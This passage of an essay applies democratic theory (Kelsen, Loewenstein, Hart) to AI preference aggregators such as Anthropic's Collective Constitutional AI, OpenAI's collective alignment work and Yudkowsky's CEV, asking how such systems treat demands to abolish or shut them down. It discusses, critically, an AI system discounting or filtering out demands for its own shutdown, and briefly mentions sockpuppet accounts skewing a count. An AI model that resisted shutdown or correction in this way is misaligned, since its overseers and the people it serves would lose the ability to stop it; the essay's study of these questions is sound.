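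Suppose instead that the new ruler was one of the 51. If the other 50 regret their vote the next morning, 99 citizens want majority rule back, but their votes have no legal effect. Only the ruler can legally restore it, and doesn't need anyone else's agreement to do so. The citizens can still protest, refuse to obey or rebel, but they have no procedure for reversing their decision.

The 60 who introduced the two-thirds rule cannot repeal it on their own either, because they are seven votes short. A society could prevent this by adopting a higher threshold only with as many votes as the new threshold would require. The two-thirds rule would then have needed 67 supporters, and the same 67 could repeal it. No similar precaution works in the case of the ruler, because no number of votes can restore majority rule without the ruler's consent.

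Unanimity lies somewhere between the two. One stubborn citizen can block a return to majority rule, so in practice it may never happen. But that citizen can only keep things as they are, while a ruler can also raise taxes, start a war and change any other law.

Hart's distinction between two kinds of parliamentary power helps describe the difference. The holder of a "self-embracing" power can use it to limit or end that power for good, while the holder of a "continuing" power keeps it whatever he does with it. If majority power is self-embracing, both the 60 and the 51 acted within their rights. If it is continuing, the question is who holds it. A simple majority loses power in both cases, because 51 votes are no longer enough. The citizens as a whole lose it only to the ruler, because under the two-thirds rule 67 of them can take back what they gave away. Someone who thinks the power is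 continuing and belongs to all the citizens together can therefore accept the two-thirds rule and reject the ruler, though Hart's distinction doesn't prove either assumption.

### Should a rule be protected if it does not choose itself?

The theorems show that voters using a fair rule may not choose to keep it. Ann and Ben used the Borda count to choose a dictator, and six of Barberà and Jackson's ten voters would give up simple majority rule for a small gain. Both can happen even if no one is confused or hates democracy. A majority's vote against majority rule therefore doesn't show that the rule is incoherent or that it worked badly for them.

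A rule's survival is also no reason to admire it. Dictatorship always passes Koray's test, and Barberà and Jackson state that they are not trying to judge which constitutions are better. Their unanimity requirement protects simple majority from being replaced, but it can leave 99 citizens with a rule they want to change.

Whether to protect a rule that its users would vote out depends on values missing from the models. Ann and Ben care only about getting option a, and the ten voters care only about winning the next vote. None of them objects to dictatorship as such or cares about being able to change their minds later, which van den Bergh thought democracy should protect. Koray and Slinko mention the economist Nicolas Houy's different approach, in which voters judge rules on their own merits and may reject a dictator who would give them what they want. If Ben is such a voter, he sides with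 Cleo, and the Borda count chooses itself by two votes to one. But a theorem cannot show that Ben ought to judge rules this way, or that anyone may overrule him if he doesn't.

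## Which view does an AI aggregator embody when it keeps or drops the preference to abolish it?

An AI aggregator combines many people's preferences into one decision, text or rule of behaviour. It can be an AI system or a process that shapes one. Its designers have to decide what happens if the people it consults want to abolish it. They may decide this without noticing, because a moderation rule or a cut-off score can settle the matter.

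In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the process worked:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. They were roughly representative of the country by age, gender, income and region.
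2. On a website called Polis, the participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how the AI should behave. They also added statements of their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to begin with, and the participants contributed 1,127.
3. Moderators reduced the statements to 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and the organisers kept the statements with the broadest agreement across both groups.
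5. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".
6. Anthropic trained a model on these instructions. During training, another model judged which of two responses fitted an instruction better.

The resulting model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and it showed less social bias. The votes therefore shaped a working AI system, though only a small one built for the experiment.

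Developers also aggregate preferences without a vote, by asking people which of two answers is better and training a model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if raters disagree for reasons the training data do not record, the usual method ranks answers as the Borda count would, which is the rule Ann and Ben used to choose a dictator.

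### Four kinds of abolition preference

An abolition preference is a preference for ending or replacing the procedure that currently counts preferences. Respondents who express one can mean very different things.

| Kind | What a respondent might write | Who could reverse it by voting |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | "Switch this off and let parliament decide." | Whoever has a vote in the procedure that takes over |
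| Replacement | "Require two thirds from now on." | The same respondents, under the new rule |
| Handover | "Let one company decide, for good." | Nobody |
| Exclusion | "Stop counting people under 30." | Only the people who still count |

When citizens vote to end voting in a state, they normally hand power to whoever goes on governing them. Shutting down an aggregator may be harmless by comparison. If a city switches off a system that collects residents' views on bus routes, the residents still elect the council, so they keep the ability to correct decisions, which van den Bergh wanted to protect.

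A shutdown can also hand power to someone else, depending on who decides next. If the participants of 2023 had voted to end the public process, control of the rules would have returned to Anthropic's employees, who had written the constitution for the company's commercial model. Anthropic could have consulted the public again later, but the participants could not have made it do so.

Exclusion can turn into a handover step by step. If 55 of 100 respondents vote to stop counting the other 45, then 28 are enough for a majority among those who remain. Those 28 can exclude the other 27, after which 15 can exclude 13. If this continues, seven majority votes in total reduce the 100 respondents to two.

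### Five designs for the 55

Suppose 55 of 100 respondents hold the same preference to abolish the system and the other 45 want to keep it as it is. The designers could have handled this in any of five ways.

| Design | What happens | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | The system does what the 55 want. | Kelsen |
| Report it | People read that the result was 55 to 45, and they decide what to do. | Neither |
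| Require a higher threshold or a delay | The proposal falls 12 votes short of 67, or has to win a second vote later. | Kelsen, as a designer of constitutions |
| Count it but bar the outcome | The published result is 55 to 45, and the system carries on. | Neither, though it serves Loewenstein's aim |
| Delete it before counting | The published result leaves out the 55. | Loewenstein, though he wanted public laws |

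Carrying out a decision to abolish the aggregator follows Kelsen's sentence of 1932 most directly, but his arithmetic also shows how this can go wrong. If 30 of the 55 people who want to abolish it prefer a shutdown and 25 prefer a handover, they agree on no alternative, like the enemies of the Weimar Republic. If the system added their answers together and switched itself off, only 30 people would support the result. The designers therefore have to count each kind of abolition preference separately.

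An aggregator that reports the result leaves the choice between Kelsen and Loewenstein to whoever reads the report. If the operators have promised to do what the majority wants, they follow Kelsen. If they first consider whether the majority is wise, they resemble the "liberal-minded men" to whom Loewenstein wanted to entrust democracy for a time. Either way, if the operators publish the figure, anyone can see that 55 people wanted a change.

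A higher threshold gives the 45 more protection than Kelsen's counting argument allows, but Kelsen accepted such thresholds in constitutions. If the system instead asks the same 100 people again after six months and a simple majority still decides, five changes of mind are enough to save it. If the 55 have not changed their minds, they get what they want. This delay also partly meets Loewenstein's worry about emotional votes, without anyone having to judge which votes were emotional.

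Barring the outcome works like an unamendable clause. Kelsen would have called such a clause legally valid, but by his arithmetic it is the worst rule of all. Loewenstein's condition that rulers must remain "irrevocably responsible to the people" supports using the bar to block a handover. But he mainly wanted to stop a dangerous movement long before it had 55 supporters, whereas this design lets the 55 speak, vote and try again.

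Deletion is closer to the party bans Loewenstein favoured, because it keeps an opinion out of the competition. It also falsifies the result. Without the 55, the count is 45 to 0 in favour of the system, so a defeat looks like unanimous approval. Under the measures Loewenstein surveyed, voters could at least see that the state had banned a party. Kelsen would have rejected deletion even if only one respondent in ten held the opinion.

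### Preferences that never reach the count

According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post announcing the results, moderators in 2023 removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible, as well as those about what the product could do rather than about values. The Collective Intelligence Project did the moderating alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic.

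The post quotes two removed statements, one that the AI should draw on the most up-to-date database and one that people with a criminal record should be kept from using AI. Huang and colleagues give two more, that the AI should report illegal activity and that it should keep up with current events. None of the four is a proposal to end the process. The post doesn't say whether anyone made such a proposal, or how the moderators would have handled it.

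The moderators would probably have removed a statement such as "Anthropic should not build this chatbot". The instructions asked for principles for the AI's behaviour, so the statement could count as irrelevant, and it is also hard to reword as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". The moderators rejected the statement about reporting illegal activity because the model could not report anything, and a model cannot decide whether a company builds it either. An abolition preference could therefore disappear for technical reasons, without anyone intending to protect the process from its participants.

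The moderators left in at least one statement hostile to the chatbot, "AI should not give advice", which if adopted would have deprived it of much of its use. Of the 61 people who voted on the statement, 27 agreed, 25 disagreed and nine passed, and it failed for lack of support. Kelsen would have wanted the organisers to put an unwelcome opinion to a vote in this way.

Removing duplicates can also weaken a widely held view. If 55 participants had each written "switch it off", the moderators would have kept one version. That would do little harm if everyone then voted on it, but participants cast only 34 votes each on average. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates would, in some sense, have preserved majority opinion better.

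A process can also exclude abolition preferences by never asking about them. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behavior. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant saw between five and 20 prompts that the researchers had selected, ranked four responses to each, and explained the choice. A participant who thought OpenAI should not be writing the Model Spec at all could not express this by ranking the responses.

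Participants could also write their own criteria for judging the responses. But in a later post about the data, OpenAI notes that it did not show these criteria to other participants, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. Even if 55 in 100 participants had written the same demand for abolition, they would not have learned that they agreed, and nobody would have voted on it.

Better counting rules cannot fix this. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares how far different training methods fall short of the result that would satisfy users best on average. It finds that the usual methods can do very badly, and that one called Nash learning from human feedback has the best guarantee. This matters a great deal to people who are choosing among responses, but someone who objects to the whole exercise needs a question that allows that answer.

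### Preferences that are counted and refused

The 2023 process had a demanding threshold for including a statement in the constitution. Each statement's score was the share of the first opinion group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second, so a score of 1 meant that everyone in both groups agreed. The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723.

A statement that 55 of 100 participants support cannot reach this score. The product cannot be higher than the agreement in either group, and at least one group's agreement is no higher than the overall 0.55, so the product is at most 0.55 however the 55 are distributed. If support is equal in both groups, about 85 per cent of each must support a statement for it to pass.

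The rule can also give a few people a veto. Suppose the software puts 90 participants in one group and ten in the other. If all 90 agree with a statement and seven of the ten do, the score is 0.7 and the statement fails. Three people have blocked a statement that 97 support, whereas blocking a proposal under a two-thirds rule would take 34. Huang and colleagues chose the score to help guard against the "tyranny of the majority". Kelsen shared that concern and accepted special protection for some minorities, but his counting argument could hardly justify this much protection.

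If applied to an abolition preference, the score would work as a higher threshold, but it wouldn't make the process militant, because every statement had to meet the same standard. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and accepted the best-supported public statements until they had the same number, so they did not set the cut-off to keep out any particular opinion.

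The cut-off also excluded the organisers' own suggestion that the AI "should act in support of democracy". Of the participants, 159 agreed with it, 47 disagreed and 34 passed. Agreement was about 67 per cent in one group and 65 in the other, so the statement scored only 0.44, while the statement that AI "should never control humans" scored 0.89. These participants seem to have been surer that AI should not control them than that it should support democracy. An aggregator of this kind is neutral about democracy, and German scholars later criticised the Weimar constitution for a similar neutrality.

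OpenAI had no fixed cut-off. Its researchers turned disagreements between participants and the Model Spec into proposals, which went through internal review. OpenAI reports that it adopted some changes, deferred others and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the higher levels of its instruction hierarchy, especially its platform-wide rules. This resembles a constitution whose most basic provisions are the hardest to amend, except that the report doesn't specify a share of participants that would be enough to amend them.

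OpenAI did not adopt two popular preferences after the review, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the report by a company that sells AI services. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not object in principle, but said it needed more research and product work to offer this responsibly.

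Neither is a preference for abolition. But the refusal of tailored political content resembles Loewenstein's reasoning, because OpenAI tried to prevent a technique of political manipulation by setting aside something many people wanted. The refusal was much milder than the party bans he advocated. OpenAI announced it, silenced nobody, and still allowed political content written for a broad audience. The difficulty is that OpenAI alone decided which popular wishes were too dangerous.

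### A procedure that may replace itself

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an aggregator that could abolish itself. This superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those improved wishes agreed. Nobody has built such a system, and Yudkowsky warned in the essay that he might drop the idea within a year.

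He wrote that the extrapolated will may replace the procedure. Humanity could use it to write a different AI, a "legislative procedure, god, or constitution", or to have the system shut down in an orderly way. He did not want to add this option as a special clause. In his view it follows from asking people what they want, since they may want the system replaced or shut down.

However, the 55 would not get a shutdown just by demanding it. If the system predicts that they would later regret it, that prediction can outweigh what they say now. Yudkowsky also denied that agreement is just a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent.

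Yudkowsky's proposal combines Kelsen's openness with Loewenstein's distrust of voters. Like Kelsen, Yudkowsky put no outcome beyond the reach of the will that decides. But that will belongs to improved versions of the voters, so what the actual voters want can be discounted, as Loewenstein discounted it when he thought somebody had manipulated them. Kelsen's complaint about Rousseau applies with some force, because the 55 would hear that they were mistaken about what they really want. They could not check this, since only the system could work out what their improved selves would choose.

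Yudkowsky recognised this danger in dealings between people. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, one should accept that, because humans are too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. He thought an AI needed different precautions. He considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, much like a constitutional court with one member and one case. He hesitated over the idea because it might give the past a veto over the future.

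Yudkowsky was also wary of making the procedure hard to change. He first proposed that the system should need more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to avoid one. He then withdrew this as a rule for the starting procedure, because people who had to compromise on every change could hardly ever abolish the need to compromise. He wanted "a sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite everything, though he did not say how strong. Kelsen had a similar reason for disliking qualified majorities.

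Yudkowsky thought that programmers should not begin with irreversible steps. This limit applies only to the programmers, so humanity could later choose a god. His procedure therefore does not seem to rule out a permanent handover, even though he hoped to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny.

He did have a way of dealing with an adviser who wants the world for himself. He deleted the adviser's name from any advice before reading it. The designers of an aggregator could similarly take a demand for a handover, replace the name of the favoured party with "one party", and ask again. Some of the 55 would give unlimited power to their own leader but not to a stranger. The names would still have to stay in the original count, because if 30 respondents want one leader and 25 want another, deleting the names makes it look as if 55 agree.

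### How far does the comparison with a state hold?

In the example of the state, the 100 citizens are the whole people, but an aggregator usually consults only a sample. If 55 of 100 randomly chosen respondents want a shutdown, the true share among everyone affected could easily be anywhere from 45 to 65 per cent, so there may be no majority for it. With a sample of 1,002, the range narrows to about 52 to 58 per cent. Even then, the result applies only to the population sampled, and the 2023 process left out people outside the United States and Americans who had paid no attention to generative AI. Kelsen's argument requires obedience to a majority of the people who have to live under a decision, and a majority of respondents may not reflect a majority of those people.

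This is a good reason to ask more people before acting, but it doesn't justify ignoring the 55. An operator who accepts a survey as good evidence of how the chatbot should behave cannot reasonably dismiss the same survey when respondents turn against the chatbot.

Another difference is that nobody elected the designers. Kelsen's constitutional court got its powers from a constitution that an elected assembly had adopted, whereas a company that bars an outcome in its own system has normally given itself that power. The 2023 participants did not choose the cut-off, the moderators or the company, and they could speak about the rules only because Anthropic had invited them. But a company that runs a chatbot has far less power over them than a state does. They can stop using the chatbot, and the state can regulate the company.

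Loewenstein's party bans were public, but a filter in an aggregator may be invisible. The members of a banned party know about the ban and can go to court where the law allows it, as the Estonian Veterans did in 1933. A respondent whose statement was filtered out may conclude that nobody else agreed. Designers can avoid this by publishing what they removed and why. Anthropic released its criteria, some examples and the anonymised data, and described the judgement calls it made, so outsiders could argue with them.

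A company may also have an interest in keeping its aggregator running. A system that discounts demands for its own shutdown protects itself from the people it is supposed to serve, whether or not anyone designed it to. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this conflict. He argued that the collective will would also decide about the AI's own code, so it would not be something external that the AI tried to satisfy. This would work only if the AI had read that will correctly, and an AI that had misread it might also misread the demand to switch it off.

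But a system that carries out every abolition preference is easy to exploit. One person with enough false accounts can pose as 55 respondents, and a well-organised party can recruit real ones. The party needs to win only one vote for a handover. Removing false accounts protects the count without taking sides, but it doesn't stop 55 real people who have agreed to give one party lasting power.

### Who should hold the switch?

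Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents for their commercial models treat shutdown differently from handover. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including decisions to correct or stop it. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power, and compares this refusal to that of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation would-be dictators have always needed. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise told models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as goals of their own, and ruled out using them to erode civic participation.

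The two rules complement each other, because accepting being switched off keeps a model from protecting itself against people, and refusing to help with a seizure of power makes it harder to use against them. The refusal is militant in Loewenstein's broad sense, since it protects democratic institutions by limiting what people may do with the system, but it doesn't restrict their votes or opinions.

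These documents concern how a model should behave towards the people responsible for it, primarily its developer. Anthropic's constitution gives the company's official decision-making the final say in disputes about oversight, on the grounds that current laws and norms make the company responsible for the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped. In the company's 2025 process, though, OpenAI decided which of the public's suggestions to adopt.

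The best design depends on what the 55 want. If they want a shutdown and the decisions will pass to a procedure in which everyone affected has a vote, the operators should carry it out, perhaps after asking a larger sample and waiting a few months. The system has no right to keep running. Kelsen's rule works better for an aggregator than for a state, because the 45 lose a tool but can still vote.

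A replacement should take effect if it has as many supporters as the new rule would require to reverse it. If people prefer a handover or an exclusion, the operators should count the preference and publish the result but refuse to carry it out, because it would take away somebody's means of correcting the decision. This overrules 55 people, who may rightly complain that unelected designers have done it. But they can repeat the demand at the next consultation, and everyone keeps their vote.

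None of the four kinds justifies deleting the preference before the count. If an aggregator bars handing power to a single ruler, deleting the preference adds no protection and only hides how many people want that. The number is useful to everyone. If 55 of 100 respondents want to replace the system with a single ruler, it is probably serving them badly, and that is useful for the other 45 to know too.

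Somebody still has to decide whether a demand is a shutdown or a handover, and the answer will often depend on what happens afterwards. The operator is a poor judge, because it can protect its own system by calling every shutdown a handover. If the operator would take over the decisions itself, it is tempted to call a handover a shutdown. Päts and Laidoner had a similar conflict of interest when they decided that the rival who was ahead of them was a danger to Estonia. An outside body with access to the raw responses and the power to order a shutdown would be a better judge.
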